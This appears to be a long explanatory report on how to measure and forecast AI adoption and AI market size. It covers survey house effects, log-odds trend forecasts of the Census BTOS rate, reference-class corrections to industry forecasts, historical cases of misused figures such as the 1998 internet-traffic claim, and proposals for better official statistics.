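*Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found rapid growth in AI use in every survey that had results for several dates, even though the levels differed. Surveys can show similar trends at different levels because many of a survey's errors repeat each time. For example, a survey that recruits too many large firms one year will probably do so the next.

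Pollsters call this repeated error a house effect, and the simplest model of it is:

- survey result = true value + house effect + noise

The house effect is constant for each source, while the noise changes with every survey. The political scientist Simon Jackman used such a model in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005) to combine five series of polls from Australia's 2004 election. His model also let the true value change from day to day.

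When two surveys overlap in time, the gap between them shows the difference between their house effects, but not the size of either one. Suppose one survey always gives 20% and another always gives 50%. The true rate could be 20%, with house effects of 0 and +30 points; 50%, with effects of −30 and 0; or 35%, with effects of −15 and +15. Repeating both surveys would reduce the noise but wouldn't show which of these is correct.

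To fix the level, a forecaster needs an anchor, which is a result known to be right. Pollsters use election results. Nobody counts every firm that uses AI, so the forecaster has to choose an anchor. The BTOS works for a forecast of what the BTOS itself will report, because its house effect is then zero by definition. Treating it as exact in a forecast of actual AI use would probably give too low a level.

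The model works better for adoption rates if the forecaster first converts percentages into log-odds:

- log-odds = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the adoption rate and the logarithm is natural. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower rates have negative log-odds. If the log-odds grow steadily, the adoption rate follows an S-shaped curve that never passes 100%.

The Ramp AI Index and the BTOS show why this helps. Each monthly BTOS figure below is the average of two surveys for that month, taken from the table Kent Applied published.

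| | Ramp | BTOS | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 17.8% | 29 | 1.40 |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 24.2% | 32 | 1.38 |

The gap widened in percentage points but hardly changed in log-odds. The two sources therefore show nearly the same growth in log-odds over those nine months, although Ramp's rate of AI use is more than twice as high. Two dates are only weak evidence that the gap will stay constant.

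The model fails when a source changes its question. When the Census Bureau broadened the BTOS question in November 2025, the rate rose by about 0.63 in log-odds, more than a year's normal growth. A forecaster who kept the old house effect would have mistaken the effect of the new wording for a boom. Comparing the survey with an overlapping source can reveal this kind of break. Ramp's rate, for example, was flat that month. The forecaster should then treat the BTOS as a new survey with a new house effect.

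One constant may not fit every sector either. The new wording raised the log-odds by about 0.5 in professional services and 1.0 in manufacturing, calculated from Allen's figures. A forecaster who applied the national correction to manufacturers would have predicted too low a rate.

House effects can also change unannounced. If Ramp signs up more ordinary firms as it grows, the AI adoption rate it reports will rise more slowly than actual AI use. Deloitte's blockchain surveys probably reached different kinds of people each year, so even the trends they showed were unreliable.

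### Combining estimates and widening the range

Ten reports that all start from one Gartner estimate are a single estimate. Partial copying is harder to handle, but a simple formula shows how much it matters. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then:

- equivalent number of independent estimates = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent reports. Nobody knows the correlation between published AI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small.

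The forecaster can then average the independent estimates, giving more weight to those with smaller expected errors. The forecaster should average shares as log-odds and sums of money as logarithms, so that one very large figure doesn't dominate the result.

The final range should usually be wider than any one expert would give. Murphy and colleagues asked panel members for ranges as well as central forecasts, and found that the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. A forecaster would therefore need to make a typical expert's range about 1.4 times as wide (1 ÷ √0.49) to reflect the disagreement too. The wider range still wouldn't cover mistakes that all the experts share.

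### Forecasting the BTOS rate for the end of 2027

Allen reports that the old BTOS rate rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it went from about 5.7% to 9.6%. In log-odds, it rose by 0.56 over the year, from −2.80 to −2.24.

The old question's level is no use for this forecast, but its pace might be. The new question gave a rate of about 18% in December 2025, which is −1.52 in log-odds. Two more years at the old pace would give:

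- −1.52 + 2 × 0.56 = −0.40
- 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.40) ≈ 40%

The same method would have predicted 26% for the survey ending on 1 November 2026, and the actual BTOS figure was 25.0%. That is encouraging, but it tests the method over less than half of the two years.

A forecaster working in December 2026 can also measure the pace on the new question. The table extends each pace to 26 December 2027. Every row except the top one starts from the 25.0% reported for 1 November.

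| Period used to measure the pace | Rise in log-odds per year | Forecast for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2025, old question | 0.56 | 40% (from 18% in December 2025) |
| 28 December 2025 to 1 November 2026 | 0.52 | 38% |
| 28 December 2025 to 3 May 2026 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 3 May to 1 November 2026 | 0.64 | 41% |

Growth since December 2025 gives 38%, close to the 40% from the old series. The choice of period alone can move the result from 33% to 41%. Short periods are unreliable because noise in a single survey, like the brief dip in February 2026, can change the result, and longer periods have given more stable ones. The old rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, or about 0.5 a year.

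The shape of the curve matters less over such a short time. If AI use were to eventually level off at 50% of firms, growth since December 2025 would imply about 35% at the end of 2027 instead of 38%. A straight-line projection would also give about 35%.

Past mistakes are a better guide to how wide the range should be. In September 2024 the BTOS rate was about 5.7%. A forecaster who extended its growth over the previous year, from 3.7%, would have predicted 8.8% for September 2025. One who extended its growth since February 2024, when it was 5.4%, would have predicted about 6%. Both forecasts would have been too low, because the actual rate was 9.6%. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the old series and found that growth went from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg estimated that date using later data, so a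 forecaster at the time couldn't have known that growth was about to speed up.

Firms' own plans erred in the other direction that year and were too high. Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024) reported that the rate of AI use was expected to rise from 5.4% in February to 6.6% by early autumn. It reached only about 5.7%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. Firms' plans did better in the three later tests, but this miss is a reason not to narrow the range just because firms expect to use more AI.

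In log-odds, the two trend forecasts missed by about 0.1 and 0.45 over a year. Allowing an error of 0.4 either way gives a range of 29% to 47% around the central forecast of 38%. A forecaster might reasonably assign about an 80% chance to the result falling in that range, although two past errors are too few to establish that probability precisely.

The range assumes that the Census Bureau keeps counting the same uses of AI. Another change as large as the one in November 2025 would raise 38% to about 53%, outside the range. The bureau has changed the wording twice since 2023, but only the November 2025 change affected which uses count. A forecaster could quote the range for an unchanged question and give a separate probability that the question will change.

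### What an 88% figure adds

Suppose the forecaster also has McKinsey's 88%. The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one divided by the square of its typical error:

- combined estimate = (*a* ÷ *A*² + *b* ÷ *B*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *A*² + 1 ÷ *B*²)

Here *a* and *b* are the estimates in log-odds, and *A* and *B* are their typical errors. The BTOS figure for December 2025 is 18%, or −1.52 in log-odds, and a typical error of 0.1 is reasonable for forecasting what the BTOS itself reports. McKinsey's 88% is 1.99. Its house effect is unknown but could easily be very large, since even the employment-weighted survey of executives differed from the BTOS by 2.8, so a typical error of 1.5 is generous to McKinsey. The 88% then gets less than half a percent of the weight and raises the combined estimate from 18% to 18.2%.

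A forecaster estimating how many firms use AI at all should give McKinsey's figure more weight than the BTOS, which is less reliable for that purpose. But McKinsey's sample is biased towards large and technology firms, so its 88% is more likely to be too high than too low. The forecaster should subtract something from it before using it, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The trend in McKinsey's figure doesn't help much either. Before weighting, the figure rose from 88.0% in 2025 to 88.5% in 2026. That is a rise of 0.05 in log-odds, about a tenth of the BTOS's pace. McKinsey's house effect relative to the BTOS must therefore have shrunk during the year, probably because the few respondents who still don't use AI work at unusual organisations that are slow to start.

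The survey is better evidence of how far organisations have scaled AI, because that trend also held among people who answered in both years. A forecaster can use it to predict how heavily respondents like McKinsey's will use AI, but not how many US firms will use it.

### Reference-class forecasting

To correct a market forecast, the forecaster has to look at how similar projections turned out, because a projection for 2029 has no overlapping measurement from which to estimate a house effect. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this approach in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), arguing that people concentrate on the details of the case in front of them and neglect the record of similar cases, the reference class.

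Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. He collected the ratio of actual to estimated cost for many projects of the same type and used the spread to adjust new estimates. Under British guidance from 2004, based on his work, planners of rail projects were to add 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for a four-in-five chance. The figures came from 46 rail projects, and far fewer cases are available for technology markets.

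In April 2026, IDC forecast that spending on AI servers and storage would exceed $1 trillion in 2029. This forecast is a suitable example because IDC regularly publishes figures for the same quantity. A reasonable reference class is forecasts made three to six years ahead for other new computing markets. The ratio here is outcome ÷ forecast, the inverse of the ratio in the earlier tables, so that multiplying the forecast by it gives the corrected figure. Forecasts for the same technology share most of their errors, so each technology counts as one case.

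| Technology | Forecasts | Average ratio of outcome to forecast | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 7 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| Cloud computing | 3 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| AI servers and storage | 2 | 2.06 so far | 0.72 |

The averages are geometric, calculated by averaging the logarithms. The last case compares IDC's two forecasts for 2028 with spending in 2025, so its ratio will rise further unless spending falls.

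The three logarithms have an average, *m*, of 0.15 and a standard deviation, *s*, of 0.60. For a new case like these:

- central estimate = forecast × e^*m*
- 80% range = forecast × e^(*m* ± 1.89 × *s* × √(1 + 1 ÷ *n*))

The multiplier is 1.89 because three cases give a poor estimate of the spread. With many cases it would be 1.28. If IDC's forecast is exactly $1 trillion, the central estimate is about $1.2 trillion, with a range of $0.3 trillion to $4.3 trillion.

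This range is too wide to settle most decisions, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower one. Treating the 12 forecasts as independent gives a range of only $0.4 trillion to $2.0 trillion, but most of the extra precision comes from counting the same mistakes about connected devices seven times.

The choice of cases also changes the result. The table omits IBM's forecast of a trillion connected devices because the forecast's date is uncertain. Including it would widen the range to between $0.2 trillion and $6.3 trillion. The table also omits blockchain because there are no comparable outcomes. IDC's blockchain forecasts were probably too high, so leaving them out makes the central estimate for AI too high.

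The forecaster can narrow the range with evidence about the case itself, but only after using the reference class to set it. IDC counted $318 billion of spending in 2025 and expected $497 billion in 2026. To reach the bottom of the range, spending would have to fall back to its 2025 level by 2029, which seems unlikely from recent growth alone. But none of the three cases includes a collapse in construction, and the companies building data centres depend on future demand for AI that nobody has observed. The forecaster could reasonably give the bottom of the range less weight, but not rule it out.

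### Why not halve every forecast?

A fixed discount is much simpler than a reference class, but dividing a forecast by *d* reduces its error, measured on a log scale, only if the forecast was more than √*d* times the outcome. Halving a forecast, for example, helps only if it was more than √2 times the outcome, or about 41% too high.

Ericsson's 2015 forecast for connected devices was too high, at 120% of the outcome, but halving it to 60% would have made it less accurate. Forrester's 2011 forecast for cloud computing was already too low, and halving it would have reduced it from 61% of the outcome to 31%.

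A discount also assumes that the next error will resemble the worst known errors. Forecasters who don't sell market research have also made AI forecasts that were too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in its 2025 exercise was about right on AI test scores but too low on revenue growth. In the three-case example, the central correction is a 16% increase, with an error of nearly a factor of four in either direction, so the record doesn't justify a standard adjustment up or down.

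### Forecasting questions about AI adoption

Forecasting platforms and expert panels ask people to predict a quantity, and the organisers later settle the question with a named source. The organisers therefore have to define adoption in advance, and the questions they wrote in 2025 and 2026 show how hard that is.

Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The organisers will take the answer from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study, using the midpoint if it gives a range. If there is no new edition, they will choose a similar study or, failing that, ask the panel for its own estimate.

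The median expert predicted 18% for 2030, after the organisers told the panel that the rate was 2.0% in September 2024, a figure from an early version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the experts were thinking mainly about the level in 2030, their forecast needs no change. If they projected growth from 2.0%, the same rise in log-odds from 4.1% would give about 31%. Readers can't tell from the published medians which they did, so anyone using the 18% today should allow for both possibilities.

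The panel was also asked to forecast what share of teaching time US schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring tools. Murphy and colleagues left this question out of their analysis because many people had misunderstood it. The background information gave the shares of students who had ever used AI or used it weekly, so some respondents may have forecast a share of students instead of a share of teaching time.

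The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, puts the share of US workers who use AI daily at 15% in May 2026. By 5 December, the site's median forecast for 2030 was 52%, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 38% and 65%. Allen gives a daily-use rate of 12% in November 2025, up 2.9 points in a year. If the log-odds kept rising at that pace, the rate would be about 40% at the end of 2030, near the bottom of the middle half. The forecasters evidently expect daily use to grow faster than it did in 2025.

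The choice of survey used to settle this question could matter as much as the trend. Allen cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey that found only 8% of workers using AI daily. Forecasters on the site also warn that people may think of AI only as chatbots and overlook the AI in their other software. If more people start to recognise it, reported daily use could rise without any change in how people work.

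Some forecasting questions attract too few people to provide much information. Only three people had answered Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI as* (2025), a question about the share who will call their deployment "mature" in 2029. Their combined estimate was 75.4%. The result also depends on what business leaders mean by "mature", and their standards may rise as the technology improves.

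The rules can even determine which forecasts count as right. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption* concerned OpenAI's lead over Anthropic among Ramp's customers in April 2026. The lead had been 24 points a year earlier. While the question was open, the crowd gave an 83% chance that OpenAI would still lead by at least 10 points and a 10% chance that Anthropic would be ahead. Ramp's original figures put Anthropic ahead by about two points.

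Ramp later changed its method, which reversed that order, but the question specified the data "as first reported", so the change should not affect the answer. Without those words, people could have argued for either result. The crowd was far too confident in any case, since OpenAI's lead was not close to 10 points by either method.

A forecasting question about the BTOS needs a similar rule for changes in the survey's wording. If the question asked what share of firms would report using "artificial intelligence", someone could argue that the survey stopped measuring this when the Census Bureau renamed the technology. A better question would accept any name for the technology, but would be cancelled if the bureau changed which uses it counts.

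## How have governments used these figures, and what could they do differently?

Governments often need a figure for a new technology before any statistical agency has measured it, so they borrow one from industry. People who repeat the figure then credit it to the government. This happened with a claim about internet traffic in 1998 and with a forecast of the AI market in 2025.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

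In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published its first report on electronic commerce, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. In it, Margherio, Henry and colleagues wrote that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later they attributed the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest long-distance carriers of internet traffic. The news agency AP reported the estimate as something "the government said".

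A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows each year by a factor of:

- 2^(365 ÷ *d*)

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5 times in a year. Other figures on the same page of the Commerce report gave reason to doubt that rate. The number of internet users had risen about 2.5 times, from under 40 million in 1996 to over 100 million by the end of 1997. For traffic to grow 12.5 times, the average user would have had to generate about five times as much within a year. That could happen once, but not year after year while most homes still used slow modems.

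In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, made a similar check over a longer period. He started from the 15 terabytes a month that the main US network carried at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, each of the world's 500 million users would have needed 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day. Even doubling every 100 days would have required about 360,000 bits per second for each user, 13 times what the modems could carry.

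Traffic did grow as fast as claimed for a short time in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled each year, which Odlyzko defined as growth of 70% to 150%. Part of his evidence was circumstantial, because most internet providers kept their traffic figures secret. But the Swiss academic network published its own, and traffic on its link from the United States grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while the link's capacity grew by 165% a year.

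The claim probably began as a statement about capacity. In *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that the Commerce Department had cited a white paper by Inktomi, an internet software company. Inktomi had credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In another message, Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and a fellow executive mostly meant the capacity of UUNET's own network, but the press and public thought they meant all internet traffic. By the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

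People took a figure for how fast one supplier was building as a measure of how fast everyone's internet use was growing, which then seemed to justify more building. Spending on AI data centres is similarly easy to mistake for a measure of AI use.

Little public information was available to correct the claim because, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, there had been no real traffic data since the publicly funded network closed in 1995. Many experienced engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. Odlyzko, summarising their replies, reported that some had kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and that the claim was useful in arguments over budgets. AT&T's internet business told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year, although the company's own researchers had publicised an estimate that it was doubling. Many AT&T managers seemed disappointed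 when Odlyzko corrected them. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the lower figure meant that the company was gaining market share, but the belief that it was losing share had helped the managers get money.

The error mattered because traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. In 2000 the head of Level 3, a network company, cited the faster rate as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003) relays Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary telecoms networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

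That estimate covers all the overbuilding, and the claim caused only part of it. The Commerce Department's share of the blame is smaller still, because network companies were repeating the claim anyway, though the department added its authority. Odlyzko also thought the myth did some good by persuading telecoms companies that their old planning methods no longer worked, though the true growth rate would have been reason enough.

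The claim was difficult to trace. TaoSecurity identified the claim's source as a telephone interview with an analyst at JD Power, but the endnote it quotes concerns online car sales.

### UNCTAD's $4.8 trillion forecast

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, put the AI market at $189 billion in 2023 and about $4.8 trillion in 2033. According to an annex, the source was Facts and Factors, a publisher of market reports, and UNCTAD applied the growth rate in the publisher's report from 2023 to 2033.

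The growth rate works out at about 38% a year:

- (4,800 ÷ 189)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.38

But the Facts and Factors forecast ends in 2030, according to the report's title. At 38% a year, the market would reach about $1.8 trillion by then, so about $3 trillion of the $4.8 trillion comes from the three years that UNCTAD added. If growth slowed to 20% a year after 2030, the market would be about $3.1 trillion in 2033.

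UNCTAD used the same method for 16 other technologies, drawing on reports from the websites of 11 publishers in all, and added the results to get a total of $16.4 trillion. It warns of possible double counting, since technologies such as AI, robotics and big data overlap.

The forecast could still prove too low. UNCTAD's method implies an AI market of about $500 billion in 2026, which is less than a fifth of Gartner's total for AI spending that year but many times Gartner's figure for AI models alone. Nobody can tell whether UNCTAD's figure is already far too low or far too high without knowing what Facts and Factors counted.

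UN bodies stated the forecast more confidently as they repeated it. UNCTAD's report says that AI is "likely" to be the largest of the 17 markets, at around $4.8 trillion. In its announcement, UNCTAD (2025) wrote that AI "is expected to reach" that value. *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (UN Geneva, 2025) said AI was "on course" to become a market worth that much, "roughly the size of Germany's economy". The comparison is misleading because a market total, unlike gross domestic product, can count the same money more than once.

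UNCTAD's main argument is a warning that a few companies and countries control AI. It supports this with evidence other than the forecast, such as the finding that 100 companies account for over 40% of the world's business investment in research and development. But publishing a commercial forecast under the UN's name gives it more credibility than its method deserves.

### The first official count of online sales

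Margherio and colleagues acknowledged in 1998 that reliable statistics for the whole economy were hard to find, so they relied on private forecasts and examples from companies. In their endnotes, forecasts of the number of US households that would bank online by about 2000 ranged from 10 million to 16 million. Even for mail order, an established trade, figures for 1996 sales ranged from $71 billion to $155 billion.

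Less than two years later, the government had its own figure. President Bill Clinton's *Statement on the First Estimate of E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2000) announced that Americans had spent $5.3 billion online in the last quarter of 1999. E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures* reports that the Census Bureau surveyed more than 12,000 randomly selected retail firms. InternetNews' *Dept. of Commerce Offers E-Commerce Stats* puts online sales at 0.64% of retail sales.

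Tweney (2000), a technology journalist, noted that the official figure was only a bit lower than estimates from the research firms Jupiter and Forrester, and that it left out travel and financial services. The figure therefore did not show that private estimates had been wildly wrong. Some private forecasts had even been too low. In its 1999 follow-up report, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that electronic commerce had grown "beyond almost everyone's expectations".

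The lasting benefit was a series with a published definition and a random sample. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Data on Fast-Growing Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2020) used it to report that the online share of retail sales had risen from 0.6% in late 1999 to 16.1% in the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic.

The retail series also had a narrow scope. The U.S. Census Bureau's first figures for several sectors showed that sales between businesses made up most of electronic commerce in 1999. Anyone who took the retail figure of 0.64% as the share of all commerce that had moved online would have made the same mistake as those who treated the BTOS's original question as a measure of all AI use.

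### Why official data can't replace industry data

US statistical agencies already collect some data on AI, but each source has a serious gap. The table uses Goldschlag's review from June 2026.

| Source | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey | Detailed questions to between 300,000 and 850,000 firms | Asks about AI only in some years, and results are about two years old when published |
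| BTOS | Results every two weeks | Only 10% to 15% of firms respond, and about 28% of state-level figures are missing |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Will measure spending on AI, starting with the 2025 survey | Had published data only for 2023 by mid-2026 |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly data on the jobs of people in more than 65,000 households | Has no questions about AI |

The delay in the Annual Business Survey is a particular problem for measuring AI use. The 2023 survey covered 2020 to 2022, and the Census Bureau published the results in autumn 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the results contain almost no information about generative AI.

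The Census Bureau withholds the missing BTOS figures because they might reveal confidential information about individual firms. A state official may therefore have no official rate of AI use to cite, and an industry survey may be the only alternative.

All surveys also have a limit that more money wouldn't remove. Goldschlag notes that firms will find it harder to judge AI's effects the longer they use it. If a company adopted AI three years ago and has since reorganised its staff and bought new equipment, its managers can't easily tell which of these changes affected the number of employees.

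The criticism that BTOS respondents know too little about their firms' AI use now looks weaker. According to Goldschlag, Census Bureau economists compared answers from respondents ranging from owners and top executives to administrative staff, and found that the respondent's role could explain only a modest difference in the overall rate of AI use. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that a survey is right just because executives answered it.

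### Proposals for better measurement

Goldschlag makes 11 recommendations, most of which build on existing surveys and records. The simplest is to ask about AI in every Annual Business Survey and run the detailed BTOS supplement every year. The Census Bureau has already tested the questions, so the main cost would be collecting and processing more answers.

He also wants the Current Population Survey to ask people whether they use AI at work and at home, and for which tasks. This would give the government its own version of the worker survey by Bick and colleagues, with a larger sample that isn't drawn from an online panel.

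Other proposals concern jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a monthly survey in which employers report vacancies, hires and layoffs. Goldschlag suggests also asking them whether they use AI, and perhaps how many hires and layoffs resulted from it. A bipartisan group of senators made a similar request. They also wanted the survey to record occupations, but Goldschlag would get those from tax forms or states' unemployment insurance records. Those records cover millions of workers, so they could show changes in a single occupation without giving employers a longer form.

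The most ambitious proposals would use AI companies' own data. An AI company could give a statistical agency a confidential list of its business customers, and the agency could match them to its register of all employers. The matched data would show the size, industry and employment growth of firms that buy AI, and would help correct for platform selection in usage logs. Goldschlag separately recommends a standard method for turning conversations into statistics about tasks, so that figures from Anthropic and OpenAI would be comparable.

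This kind of access could prevent a repeat of what happened after 1995, when internet traffic moved to private networks and the public figures on it stopped. But it would need lasting agreements, not just voluntary publication.

Comparisons between the United States and Europe would improve if both asked some firms the same question. The Census Bureau could ask a random part of the BTOS sample Eurostat's question, including its list of technologies. Answers from 2,000 firms with at least ten employees would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. That is small enough to show how much of the 11-point gap between the BTOS rate and the projection from European data comes from the difference in questions.

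The same method would help whenever an agency changes the wording of a question. If the Census Bureau had given half its respondents the old question and half the new one in November 2025, about 10,000 firms would have answered each. The bureau could then have measured the seven-point jump to within about one point, and users could have linked the two series.

The government had adopted only part of this programme by mid-2026. The 2025 Annual Integrated Economic Survey was due to include questions for firms in many sectors about their AI spending. If its results take as long as earlier ones, they won't appear before the second half of 2027. The Census Bureau had run two AI supplements to the BTOS, and the Federal Reserve had added questions about AI to its annual household survey. Washington state had begun to require employers to report their workers' occupations.

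In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration also told the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on jobs. The plan and two bills in Congress called for a research hub to coordinate the work. When Goldschlag wrote, there were also proposals for a supplement to the Current Population Survey, annual AI questions in the Annual Business Survey, and data-sharing agreements with AI companies, but none had been adopted. In October the Census Bureau changed the BTOS again, but only to rename the technology and update the examples.

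### Questions to ask before citing a figure

Officials will have to keep using industry figures, at least for recent developments and small areas. They can avoid the worst mistakes by asking five questions:

1. Who was asked?
2. What exactly did they report?
3. Who paid for the figure?
4. What did the publisher's last forecast say?
5. Would the decision change if the figure were half as large, or twice as large?

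Most of these questions take only a few minutes to answer if the publisher discloses its methods. For UNCTAD's forecast, the annex points directly to a commercial report. For the internet claim, a call to UUNET in 1998 might have shown that its executives meant capacity. If the publisher won't say whom it asked or what it counted, the official should name the publisher in the text and avoid phrases such as "AI is on course to".

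A figure's source of funding is a reason to check it but not to reject it. Odlyzko's estimate was right even though he worked for AT&T, a competitor of UUNET's parent company.

Comparing a forecast with the publisher's previous one gives a quick idea of how uncertain it is. An energy ministry that used IDC's November 2024 forecast of AI infrastructure spending in 2028 would have seen the forecast double within three months, and could reasonably have concluded that the next one might change just as much.

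The answer to the last question determines how much work to put into the others. Suppose a government wants to offer free advice to firms that don't use AI. If the adoption rate is 25%, three-quarters of firms are potential clients, and if it is 50%, half are. The programme makes sense either way, so an official can cite the BTOS without investigating further. Building power stations for data centres is different, because some would sit idle if demand were half the forecast, and there would be shortages if it were double. The ministry would need a range instead of a single forecast, and it could approve the first stations now and make approval of the rest depend on how much electricity data centres actually use.
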